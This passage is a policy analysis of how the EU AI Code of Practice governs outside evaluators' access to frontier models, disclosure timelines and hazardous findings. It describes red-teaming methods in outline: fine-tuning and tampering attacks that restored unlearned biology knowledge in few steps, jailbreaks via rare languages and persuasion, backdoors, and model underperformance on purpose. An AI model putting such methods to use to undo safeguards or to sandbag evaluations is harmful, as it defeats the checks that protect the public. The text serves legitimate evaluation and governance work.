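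The evaluator's reading seems better, though it doesn't entitle evaluators to every kind of access. The Code requires evaluators to minimise deliberate underperformance by the model, so they have a reason tied directly to the Code if they request activations to check for it, but not if they request gradients to run a multiple-choice test.

It may still be hard to prove what the state of the art is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field because the technology changes so quickly. Marta Ziosi was also a vice-chair for the Code's safety chapter. Under Measure 10.1, a company that relies on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method must keep a justification for its choice and give it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office can therefore ask why an evaluator got no access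 to logits, but this measure doesn't require the company to explain unless asked.

### Three proposed levels of access

Charnock and colleagues tried to make these standards more concrete. They surveyed published evaluation reports, existing standards and research on models with public weights, and distinguished three aspects of access: the model, information about it, and time. They sorted model access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, and information into minimal, substantial and comprehensive. They combined these into three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below.

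| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Prompts and outputs, chains of thought, helpful-only versions, snapshots from training, and the ability to switch safety filters on and off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, token probabilities, control over how the software picks tokens, and the safety filters' responses | Full access to activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, and direct access to the filters |
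| Training data | Excluded topics and sources, topics with both peaceful and harmful uses, areas covered by fine-tuning and safety training, and the model specification | Nothing | A detailed breakdown of the data, how the company selected it and what safety precautions it took |
| Deployment | System prompt, tools and permissions | Non-public settings for tools and data, and the settings used to generate answers | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
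| The company's own tests | Statements about its test runs, such as conflicting results, dangerous tendencies and elicitation methods | Detailed descriptions of methods | Full reports and transcripts, and analyses of how well the safeguards work |
| Safeguards | A list of safeguards, their measured performance, and the design of filters and refusals | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data and rules on staff access |
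| Time | At least 20 business days | Nothing | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, release decisions that depend on the results, or cases where secure tools make such access practical |
| Standard in the Code, as the authors read it | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

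Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box access, although other classifications often reserve it for white-box access. AL1 also offers more than its "black-box" label suggests, because evaluators can learn far more from a helpful-only version with the filters switched off than from the public product.

The last row is the authors' reading of the Code, and the AI Office has not adopted that reading. They relied on public information about what companies had provided, so they may have put some items at the wrong level if companies had private arrangements. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation, expect the levels to change, and caution that best practice or even the state of the art may not be enough to comply.

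A more basic problem with the mapping is that an evaluator could reasonably claim that at least some of AL3 is already the state of the art. Appendix 3.4 names activations, gradients and logits in its description of adequate access, yet full access to them appears only in AL3, which the mapping places beyond the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues put AL3 there because, as of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. But the Code defines the state of the art by the forefront of research as well as by what companies do, and researchers have used white-box methods on open models for years.

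AL1 is probably too low as a normal minimum. Many minor updates will be exempt from outside evaluation, and most of the models that still need it will have a real gain in capability. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL2 or AL3 for such models. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies today, since it is unlikely to create significant security risks. If they are right, and the preamble does mean that companies must often meet the state of the art, AL2 is a more sensible starting point for a flagship model.

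A company can still choose a different depth for each aspect. Token probabilities give steadier results from fewer samples, so they can partly make up for a short evaluation. More documents won't help an evaluator who has no time to read them. Some problems are hard to find without looking inside the model, however much information the company supplies. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

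### Does deeper access change the results?

Researchers were debating how much access evaluators need before the Code came out. Charnock and colleagues cite *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) for the point that testers who see only a model's outputs cannot reliably detect jailbreaks and backdoors. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so a clean result may just mean that nobody tried a prompt that would expose the problem.

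*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box testing. It argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, which provides direct evidence of how the system behaves, works for any type of model and carries fewer of the risks of deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. Its argument is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, because black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

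In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much more evaluators could learn from deeper access. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and tried to remove its knowledge of potentially dangerous biology, a process called unlearning. They used eight unlearning methods and took eight snapshots of each. Adding one model from another team gave them 65 models to test.

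They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five used only prompts, some written by people and others found by automated search. The other six tampered with the model by disturbing its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it. The biology test has four answer options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. The table shows results for the original model and four of the unlearning methods.

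| Model | Score before attacks | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting achieved the best overall balance between removing biology knowledge and preserving general ability. An evaluator who tested the model only with prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but tampering brought almost all of it back. Tamper attack resistance withstood tampering best, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluently.

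Recovery also took little training. All the fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, and a single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Although the fine-tuning used biology papers, so little training is unlikely to have taught the model the subject again. The recovered scores also stopped at about the original model's level, as one would expect if the knowledge had been there all along.

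The results also matter for closed models, whose users can send only prompts. The better of two types of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. In a tougher check, the UK's AI Security Institute supplied a prompt attack that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. So a tester who can fine-tune gets a fairly cautious estimate of what some future prompt might extract. Adding tampering results to a statistical model that predicted the worst prompt attack also raised the correlation between its predictions and the actual outcomes from 0.77 to 0.83, a modest but useful gain.

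The first row of the table shows that tampering did slightly worse than prompting on the original model, which had no suppressed ability to recover. Deeper access seems to help mainly when training has suppressed an ability. If the ordinary model merely refuses to answer, a helpful-only version might therefore provide much of the benefit at AL1. It would help much less if the company had applied unlearning to that version too.

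The experiments used only one small model and its variants, and larger models may behave differently. In a second experiment on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between the two. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected tampering attacks, defences and standard measurements in one toolkit, which should make it easier to repeat such tests on other models. All three papers in favour of deeper access share an author, Stephen Casper, so they aren't fully independent.

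### A biology evaluation at each level

Suppose a company has used unlearning to remove dangerous biology knowledge from a new model, trained it to refuse harmful requests and added a filter. It asks a biosecurity group to check whether the model could help someone cause an outbreak. The company and the group are invented, but the scores in this example come from the representation rerouting model in Che and colleagues' experiment.

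At AL1, the group switches off the filter, uses the helpful-only version of the model and reads its chains of thought. After four weeks of work on prompts, the model scores 28%, barely better than guessing, and its reasoning looks like genuine confusion. The group reports that the model knows little about the subject, and misses the knowledge that unlearning has hidden.

The result depends on when the company made the helpful-only version. If it split that version off before the unlearning, the group might score close to 70% on the first day. The evaluator should therefore ask how the company produced each version. The Code's requirement to provide relevant information supports this request.

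At AL2, the group fine-tunes the model on about a hundred extracts from ordinary biology papers, and the score rises to 66%. The group now knows that the unlearning is shallow. It can also use token probabilities to check whether the correct answers were already relatively likely before the fine-tuning. But it may still miss a backdoor, or a strategically hidden ability that these extracts do not bring out. It also needs to check that the extracts did not contain the answers.

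With AL3, the group could look for the knowledge in the model's activations and find out whether the relevant papers were in the training data. It could also test the filter separately with thousands of disguised requests, and read the company's internal reports to see whether its own team had already found the problem. Even then, a multiple-choice test can't show whether a beginner could carry out the laboratory work. A probe may also flag general scientific vocabulary as dangerous knowledge, and the group might not have time to study everything it receives.

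The company might accept the 66% and still argue that the release is safe because its customers can't fine-tune the model. That is a fair argument, since the score shows what someone could recover with deep access, which ordinary users don't have. But its case would then depend on keeping the weights secure and never offering fine-tuning, and an evaluation at AL1 would not have revealed that dependence.

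### Security limits and safeguards

Deeper access also gives outsiders more to leak or misuse. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used token probabilities to uncover details of a model's architecture, and other work suggesting that white-box access could help someone reconstruct some of a model's weights. Notes on a successful fine-tuning attack would be useful to a criminal. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version of the model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might also accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

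Besides weighing these risks, a company that grants deep access must take appropriate security precautions. The duty to give outside evaluators access applies "without prejudice to" the first point of Appendix 4.4, so an evaluator cannot use its right to adequate access to avoid the background checks required there. A company must run these checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to an unreleased model's weights or to the systems that control access to them.

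Someone who only sends prompts does not read or change the weights, so this rule shouldn't affect an AL1 evaluation. Whether it applies to fine-tuning is less clear. Fine-tuning creates an altered copy of the weights even if the evaluator never handles the file, so a cautious company may treat it as write access. The Code doesn't specify what the check must cover or how long it may take, so a company acting in good faith should complete it before the evaluator's 20 days begin.

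Other security rules make it difficult to send an unreleased model to an evaluator's own computers. The company must keep a register of every copy of the weights, encrypt them in transit and, where appropriate, in storage, and decrypt them only into temporary memory for legitimate use. It must also protect the interfaces to the weights, for example by limiting the rate of outputs. That limit could slow an evaluation that needs hundreds of thousands of answers. Appendix 3.2 lists rate limits among the settings that testers may adapt, so the company should be able to raise the limit for an evaluator and rely on its other protections.

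In practice, deep access will mostly take place on the company's own machines. Charnock and colleagues describe several ways to arrange it:

- Structured access: the evaluator uses a special interface to request activations or start a fine-tuning run, while the weights stay on the company's servers.
- Secure enclaves: the evaluator's code and the company's model meet in an isolated part of a computer, so neither side has to reveal its secrets to the other. Everyone involved still has to be online at the same time.
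- Zero-knowledge proofs: the company proves a fact about its model or data without revealing the underlying information. These methods probably need to become more efficient before they can handle large models routinely.
- On-site work: the evaluator uses a supervised room at the company, as inspectors do in some other industries.

They also recommend ordinary controls, such as non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts, access only to what each person needs, and records of who did what.

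Record-keeping can conflict with a protection for the evaluator. Under Appendix 3.5, a company must not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's tests without express permission. Otherwise it could train the model on the test questions or patch only the attacks it had seen, and the model would do better on the next evaluation without being any safer. But the same records would help the company catch an evaluator who was misusing a helpful-only version. One solution is to log connections and types of operation without their content. Another is for the evaluator to let a security team keep the full record for a limited period, provided the people who train the model cannot see it.

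All of this takes staff time, and the people who understand the systems are likely to be busy just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms, such as AEF-1, and a dedicated liaison. They expect these measures and the technical safeguards to make the risks manageable, largely because similar ones work in other industries. That seems plausible for AL2. A company that already sells fine-tuning to its customers has little reason to call it too burdensome to offer to a vetted evaluator, although fine-tuning a helpful-only version would need tighter control. The claim is much less certain for AL3, because there are no known outside trials on closed models.

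## What access and protection do independent researchers get after release?

Once a model is on the market, anyone with an account can test it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that outsiders got past released models' safeguards by writing in less common languages, by using persuasion, and by fine-tuning models through the companies' own services. But ordinary customers pay for access and see only the version with all its safeguards. They also risk losing their accounts, because the leading companies' terms of service prohibited most such testing when the paper was written.

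According to Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024), the AI Act requires red-teaming and risk assessments but sets no minimum conditions for researchers' access, and British and American proposals on access were not binding. Measure 3.5 of the Code fills part of this gap. It requires signatories to monitor their models after release. Most of the methods it lists, such as bug bounties and anonymous reporting channels, are only examples, but signatories must give independent evaluators free access unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer for the risk in question.

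If a researcher shows that a company's risk assessment was materially inaccurate, the company must update its Model Report and carry out a new full assessment, which may again involve hired outside evaluators.

### Free access to what?

Samwald and colleagues list three things that evaluators must be able to use free of charge:

- the most capable version on the market with regard to the systemic risk
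- that version's chains of thought, if available
- the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version if one exists, along with any available chains of thought.

The second item probably requires a company to provide its model's chains of thought if the model produces any, even if the company hides them from customers. The company might argue that hidden chains of thought are not "available", but that reading would make the item almost useless, since evaluators can already see whatever the public sees.

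The list does not mention logits, activations, gradients or fine-tuning, and there is no minimum period. Of Charnock and colleagues' three access levels, it is closest to AL1. Researchers who need to look inside a closed model have no clear right to do so after release.

The company can provide access through an API (an interface that lets software send prompts to the model), on its own premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights. Publishing the weights gives everyone the first item. But if the company also has a helpful-only version, it still has to give some evaluators access to that version.

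Free access must also be "adequate", and how much that costs depends on the test. At a hypothetical price of one cent per answer, $1,000 pays for 100,000 answers, which is plenty for many jailbreak studies. At a hypothetical $20 per attempt at a long hacking task, it pays for only 50 attempts. A small fixed allowance could therefore be adequate for studying one risk but far too little for another.

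### Who gets in

The company must give access to an "adequate number" of evaluators, a term the Code does not define. It must also publish suitable criteria for assessing applications. The number of evaluators, the criteria and the security measures may differ for the three kinds of access.

Anyone can buy access to the public version, so giving it free to a university group adds little danger. Chains of thought are more commercially sensitive because a competitor could train its own model on them. A helpful-only version is the most dangerous of the three, so the company has good reason to check researchers' identities and require them to work in a supervised room. A company might reasonably admit fifty groups to the public version and only five to the helpful-only one.

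The company could also set the criteria for the helpful-only version so high that nobody meets them. The Code does not require it to give reasons for a refusal, hear an appeal or involve outsiders in the selection. The Model Report also does not have to show how many researchers applied or were accepted, because its sections on outside evaluators cover only those engaged before release. The AI Office can obtain the company's key decisions under Measure 10.1, but only by requesting them.

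### What the company may do with the results

The ban on storing or analysing outsiders' test data without permission applies only to evaluations before release. After release, a signatory may access, store and analyse evaluation results without permission, but only to assess and mitigate systemic risk from the model. It still needs the evaluator's permission to train its models on the test inputs or outputs.

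The looser rule probably exists because companies monitor released models for misuse, and an account that nobody could inspect would attract criminals posing as researchers. But the rule can make research harder. A company might notice a new jailbreak in its logs and block it within days, before the researcher has finished measuring how often it works. The Code allows this because it reduces risk.

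The ban on training also has a likely gap. The Code's glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, so a company could argue that the ban doesn't stop it from training a small safety filter on a researcher's prompts. The filter would then block those prompts and close variants, and the next researcher to use the same test set might overestimate the model's safety. Anyone who needs a test set to stay secret should agree on stricter terms with the company before testing.

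### The promise not to retaliate

Signatories also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against the evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. A lawsuit for breaking the terms of service would be legal retaliation. Technical retaliation presumably includes suspending an account or slowing it down, though the glossary does not define the term. The promise holds as long as the evaluators meet five conditions:

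1. They do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless they have express permission.
2. They do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they do come across such data, they collect only what is necessary, do not spread it, and delete it as soon as the law allows.
3. They do not intentionally do anything with their access that would put public safety or security at significant risk.
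4. They do not use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others in the supply chain. Disclosure under policies and timelines agreed in advance does not count as a threat.
5. They follow the company's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, which normally may not hold up publication for more than 30 business days.

The word "intentionally" protects evaluators from the consequences of accidents. In a cyber evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a model targeted a real open-source project. A researcher whose test went wrong in the same way would probably keep the protection, but someone who knew what had happened and reran the test without better isolation would have a much weaker case.

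The Code does not specify who decides whether an evaluator has met the conditions. In practice the company will decide first, since it controls the account. The company also writes the disclosure procedure in the fifth condition, so it could add awkward requirements, as long as they stay within the limit on delays.

Automated suspensions are another problem, because misuse-detection software may not be able to distinguish a biosecurity researcher from a criminal who types the same prompt. If it locks the researcher's account, the company can call this routine enforcement and deny that it was retaliation. The sensible solution is to mark evaluators' accounts in advance, which is easy because the company selected the evaluators itself.

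A company could also put pressure on researchers in ways that are neither legal nor technical, such as complaining to their university or turning down their next application. The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include not retaliating "in any form" against people who learn of systemic risks through their work for the company and report them to the authorities. That wording is unlikely to help researchers with free access, because they do not normally work for the company.

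### How this compares with a safe harbour

In computer security, a safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed extending it to research on AI models, with companies committing not to sue these researchers or suspend their accounts.

| | Measure 3.5 of the Code | Safe harbour proposed by Longpre and colleagues |
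|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Independent evaluators selected by the company | Anyone who does good-faith research and follows the disclosure rules |
| Research covered | Testing related to systemic risk | Testing for any flaw, including outputs that the usage policy forbids |
| Legal action by the company | None in retaliation for testing or publication | None, and the company also waives conflicting terms of use |
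| Accounts | No technical retaliation | Reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, with appeals and reinstatement |
| Who judges the researcher's conduct | Not specified | Not the company alone |
| Legal action by others | Not covered | The company makes it known that the research was in good faith |
| Version with fewest safeguards | Yes, for those selected | No commitment |

The proposal would protect far more people, but most of them would still have access only to the public version. It would also cover topics that the Code largely omits. One of the paper's examples is an artist who found that the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted work and whose account the company repeatedly suspended. Copyright is not one of the Code's four compulsory risks, so someone doing similar research would probably have no claim to access or protection under Measure 3.5.

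Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, though they withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. They also reported that people chose safer topics or shared their findings only with friends for fear of the consequences. They drew this evidence from informal discussions with each other and their colleagues, and acknowledged that the sample was skewed. It also left out anyone who had been too worried to start. The evidence shows that researchers faced these problems in early 2024, but not how common they were.

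One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. The paper answers that protection depends on what people did, which a court or reviewer can judge afterwards, and that malicious use stays illegal. This works well for lawsuits but less well for account access, where a company may have to decide within minutes whether to stop someone.

For researchers' accounts, Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already did something similar for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, companies could run a transparent appeals process. The Code also relies on advance approval, but lets the company choose the researchers. Longpre and colleagues warned that companies might choose only a few partners or exclude their critics, and nothing in Measure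 3.5 would make that difficult.

### What the promise leaves out

The promise covers "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means those who received access under the measure. A doctoral student whose application fails can still buy ordinary access and run the same tests, but the company may suspend the student for prompts that a selected researcher can send without that risk. This is a serious weakness, given how much uninvited testers have found.

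It also binds only the signatory. A person whose private data turned up in a test could still sue the researcher. If the researcher reached the model through a cloud company, that company could close the account under its own rules.

Criminal law still applies. Longpre and colleagues pointed out that knowingly generating certain content, especially images and video, can be a crime in some countries, even for research. Their safe harbour would not prevent prosecution, because a company can give up only its own claims. They wanted governments to issue clear guidelines and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbours. The US Department of Justice had already said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research.

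The Code gives the researcher no way to enforce the promise. It provides no complaints procedure, compensation or right to get an account back. A researcher can inform the AI Office, which may conclude that the company is not following the Code, but that could take months and might not restore access. If the company repeats the promise in its access agreement, the researcher may have a claim under contract law, so asking for this in writing is worthwhile.

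### What companies have published

A general search in late 2026 found no selection criteria that any signatory had published under Measure 3.5. The search result is weak evidence about companies such as Google and Microsoft, whose criteria may be hard to find. Anthropic and OpenAI describe programmes for outside researchers, but the descriptions do not mention the measure, and the programmes offer considerably less than it requires.

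Anthropic offers researchers $1,000 in API credits, and more in rare cases, for work on safety topics it considers a high priority (*What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, 2026). The credits apply only to standard models. Anthropic reserves non-public models for a very small number of partners who test before release. Unsuccessful applicants get no reply or explanation. This is understandable when thousands of people sometimes apply in a week, but it makes it hard to tell whether the selection is fair.

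OpenAI (2025) likewise offers up to $1,000 in credits, which last a year and work only with publicly available models. It reviews applications four times a year. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* gives more detail on selection. Applicants need a link to a research organisation or a non-profit that does research, and the company checks that they are legitimate and that the project fits its priorities. These amount to selection criteria for credits, but not for access to a helpful-only version. Even researchers on OpenAI's safety fellowship, who receive a stipend and mentoring, get no access to internal systems.

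Both companies still apply their usage policies to participants. OpenAI lets suspended researchers appeal. Anthropic may grant an exemption to a researcher who already works closely with one of its employees, but not to other participants. Longpre and colleagues had complained about this kind of favouritism, saying they had a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI helped researchers get into its programmes.

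Anthropic's rules on disclosure also fall short of what the Code promises. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), last updated five months before the Code was published, has a safe harbour for people who report technical flaws in the company's websites and systems. The safe harbour excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of models, although the company welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email. Anthropic alone decides whether someone acted in good faith. It supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written notice, with no time limit. The policy would need a time limit to serve as the disclosure procedure the Code requires.

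Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Participants get free access to a model with the same safeguards as the company's most advanced public one. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement and let Anthropic use their data for model development. They may not reveal a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has been fixed. A company may reasonably buy information on these terms, and the Code lists bug bounties as a separate monitoring method. But the bounty is not a substitute for access under Measure 3.5, because Anthropic can keep the findings secret indefinitely.

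Claude Mythos 5 may be the closest example of the third kind of access. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Releases Guardrail-Free Mythos 5 to Security Researchers*, it is the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5 but without the safety classifiers (filters that detect harmful requests or answers). Anthropic gives it to vetted cybersecurity researchers but has not fully explained how it vets them, though Measure 3.5 requires published criteria. Removing the classifiers does not necessarily produce a helpful-only version, because the model itself may still refuse some requests.

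## How are hazardous and confidential findings handled?

An evaluator may finish a test with three kinds of information that it shouldn't simply post online. Commercial secrets, such as a model's architecture or training methods, would help a competitor. Security details, such as a safety filter's settings or a working jailbreak, would help someone get past the company's protections. Hazardous findings, such as a transcript in which the model corrects a mistake in a weapon plan, would help someone cause harm directly.

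A company can waive its own commercial secrecy, and it can make a jailbreak much less dangerous by blocking it. A hazardous transcript stays dangerous even if the company agrees to its release or fixes the model, because the corrected plan in the transcript still works just as well. One test record may contain all three kinds of information, so someone often has to separate them before publishing anything.

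The Code has no separate regime for hazardous findings. The rules come from clauses that mostly serve other purposes and from Article 78 of the AI Act, which covers confidentiality.

| | Commercial secrets | Security details | Hazardous findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's duty before release | Agree to protect them, if it needs access to them | Have appropriate information security | Have appropriate information security |
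| Evaluator's duty after release | Whatever it has agreed with the company | Follow the company's disclosure procedure | Follow the procedure and not intentionally put public safety at significant risk |
| Reason to delay a researcher's publication beyond 30 business days | Probably not | Yes, if publication would materially increase the systemic risk | Yes, if publication would materially increase the systemic risk |
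| Company's report to the AI Office | Included | Included | Included |
| Company's public summary | Company may remove them | Company may remove them if they would weaken its safeguards | No separate ground for removal |
| Interests that *Article 78* protects once officials have the information | Trade secrets and intellectual property | Trade secrets and public security | Public and national security |

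### The 30-business-day rule

The company promises not to retaliate against researchers with free access after release only if they follow its disclosure procedure. Under Measure 3.5, that procedure must specify that the company cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. If a researcher reports a jailbreak on Monday 5 October 2026, the company can delay the paper until 16 November, assuming no public holidays fall in between. The limit applies whether or not the company has fixed the problem, which gives it a good reason to fix it quickly.

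The company may take longer if this is "exceptionally necessary". The Code's example is a disclosure that would materially increase the systemic risk. Other grounds are possible, but embarrassment or an approaching product launch should not count, given the Code's purpose. The word "necessary" should also limit how much the company holds back. If only the prompts are dangerous, the company has no need to withhold the rest of the paper.

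The Code does not specify who decides whether the exception applies. In practice the company decides first, and Measure 3.5 does not require it to consult the AI Office, give the researcher reasons or set an end date. The phrase "longer timeline" suggests that the delay must end eventually, but a company could keep extending it, and there is no appeal against its decision.

A researcher who disagrees can wait, negotiate a shorter version of the paper, or publish and argue that the exception did not apply. A researcher who publishes and turns out to be wrong loses the protection. Complaining to the AI Office is safer, and officials can ask the company for its records of key decisions, but any penalty would be indirect. The European Commission states that the Code imposes no obligations, so a fine must be based on a breach of the Act, and Article 55 does not mention publication. For signatories,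 the Commission says it will focus enforcement on monitoring adherence to the Code. A company that abused the exception could therefore expect questions, but it could also withdraw from the Code at any time.

The company has one reason not to use the exception casually. If it claims that publishing a finding would materially increase the systemic risk, it will struggle to claim that its own risk assessment still holds, unless the assessment already accounted for the problem. The company must update its Model Report when a finding materially undermines the assessment, so the AI Office should learn of most findings serious enough to justify a long delay, though it may not learn of the delay.

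The 30-day rule does not apply to evaluators whom a company engages before release. Their contract determines when they can publish.

### What reaches the AI Office

Under Measure 7.7, a company must give the AI Office its Model Report without redactions, except those required by national security laws that apply to the company. It cannot redact a passage just because the passage contains trade secrets or a dangerous transcript. The company can send the report through a public link or a sufficiently secure channel specified by the AI Office, though only the secure channel makes sense for a transcript about weapons.

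Measure 7.3 requires the company's report to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and explain how the testers ran and scored each evaluation. The report must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when its capabilities are fully elicited. For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks.

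Five samples are enough to show what a test looked like but will often miss rare failures. If 3 of 200 answers are dangerous, five random samples have only about a 7% chance of including any of them. The Code partly solves this by requiring the company to add any trajectory (a full record of what the model did during a task) that materially informs the understanding of a risk, but the company decides which trajectories qualify. A company could play down a result by sending five unremarkable samples and describing the dangerous answers in a sentence, but that would break the requirement.

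A company may have no samples from external pre-release evaluations to send to the AI Office, because it needs the evaluator's permission to store them. The evaluator can let the company keep a few, or can send samples directly to the AI Office. The Code expressly provides for direct reporting only for the description of the access and resources the evaluator received, but nothing in it seems to prevent the evaluator from reporting samples directly too.

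Under Measure 7.4, the company must also include any available reports by evaluators engaged before release. It must respect existing confidentiality obligations and let the evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings. Including a report does not imply that the company agrees with it.

The "control over publication" clause governs only how the company passes the reports on. It doesn't give evaluators a right to publish or cancel a non-disclosure agreement. The Code's definition of independence doesn't clearly help either, because it concerns the company's control over an evaluator's conclusions, and a company could keep those conclusions secret without trying to change them. Evaluators should therefore settle their publication rights before they start work.

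A non-disclosure agreement that protects only the company is a weak reason to withhold a report from the AI Office, because the company can waive it. A duty to someone else, such as a government that supplied part of the test, is a more plausible reason, but Measure 7.3 still requires the company to report the relevant results.

Companies file separate reports on serious incidents, such as a death or a major cyberattack involving a model, and redact whatever other EU law requires them to. A dangerous answer in a controlled test would not normally be a serious incident, since it has not harmed anyone.

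### What reaches the public

The public is entitled to much less information. Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish summaries of their Model Reports only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. Companies don't have to publish one for a similarly safe or safer model.

Samwald and colleagues allow companies to remove material to keep safety and security measures effective or to protect sensitive commercial information. The first reason clearly covers a jailbreak, but it might not cover a dangerous answer, because publishing the answer would help an attacker without weakening any safeguard. This gap matters little in practice, since a high-level summary can leave the answer out and publishing the answer would not mitigate the risk.

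The more serious problem is that "necessary" and "high-level" give the company wide discretion. It could write that outside testers "identified areas for improvement in biological safeguards" when the testers had found that the safeguards failed. The AI Office could check that sentence against the full report, but the public could check it only if the evaluator had published its own account.

### What officials must keep secret

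Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and intellectual property, investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information. Trade secrets are protected except in the cases listed in the EU's trade secrets directive.

Article 55 applies these confidentiality duties to information obtained from providers of models with systemic risk. The Code's preamble confirms that they also cover what signatories send to the AI Office under the Code. An evaluator hired by a company could argue that it is not involved in applying the Act, so in practice its confidentiality duties come mainly from its contract.

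Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risk and exercise their powers. They must protect the data with adequate and effective cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it. These last two duties are probably the most useful part of the article for hazardous findings, because a hostile state would be tempted to steal a collection of the most dangerous answers from every leading model. The AI Office therefore shouldn't keep the transcripts longer than necessary, but the article sets no fixed period, and the office may reasonably want to keep some to compare with the next model.

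The article does not prevent authorities from issuing warnings or exchanging information with each other. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement with them guarantees adequate confidentiality. This permission might not cover the UK's AI Security Institute, which has the expertise to check a dangerous finding but no regulatory powers. The Commission might need the company's consent or another legal basis to consult the institute.

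*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the Code's separate Transparency chapter, which describes Article 78 as requiring whoever receives a company's information to keep it confidential and secure. On this reading, the article is a reason to trust officials with sensitive material, and companies can't use it as a general excuse to withhold that material.

### Classified material

Some knowledge about weapons is classified, so most evaluators cannot lawfully see it or write test questions about it. Measure 3.2 lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" as an example of an evaluation method but does not explain the term. Presumably a tester uses unclassified tasks that require similar knowledge and skills, and infers from the results how the model would perform on the classified ones.

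The substitute tasks may be easier or harder than the real ones. The Code requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that their results are a suitable guide to what the model does outside the test. To check this, someone with a security clearance has to compare the substitute tasks with the classified material. A private evaluator may therefore need a government's help to find out whether its test is valid.

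The results may also be hard to pass on. The exception in Measure 7.7 is not limited to the national security laws of EU countries, so an American company may have to withhold details under American law. The AI Office could then receive a conclusion that it cannot check. However, the law must require the redaction, and a request from an agency or the company's own view that the subject is sensitive is not enough.

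### A biological weapons finding on each route

Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model gives material help with a biological weapon. Without safeguards, the model regularly corrects mistakes that would have stopped a person with basic training. A jailbreak gets the same help from the safeguarded model in 3 of 200 attempts. Each route would handle this hypothetical finding differently.

Before release, a biosecurity group hired by the company makes the discovery. It tells the company and lets a small security team study the three transcripts, but keeps the rest of its test set private. The company will probably strengthen the safeguards and repeat the assessment. The evaluator can't veto the release. If the new safeguards stop the jailbreak, the company may go ahead with the release even though the model still has the underlying knowledge.

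The AI Office should receive the full result in the Model Report, including the three transcripts. If the company uses the Code's grace period, officials may have only the interim report when the model goes on the market. The public may see only a line in the summary, though the evaluator can publish more if its contract allows.

The company might also cancel the release. Because the Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market, the AI Office might then never hear about the finding, even if the company keeps using the model internally. Officials could ask the company, but they would need some reason to.

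**After release**, an independent researcher with free access finds the jailbreak and reports it on 5 October. The company may analyse the results to reduce the risk, and it blocks the prompts two weeks later. The researcher sends the company a draft paper with the success rate and the experts' judgement of how much the answers would help, but without the prompts and answers. The company would find it hard to argue that this version materially increases the risk, so the researcher should be free to publish from 16 November.

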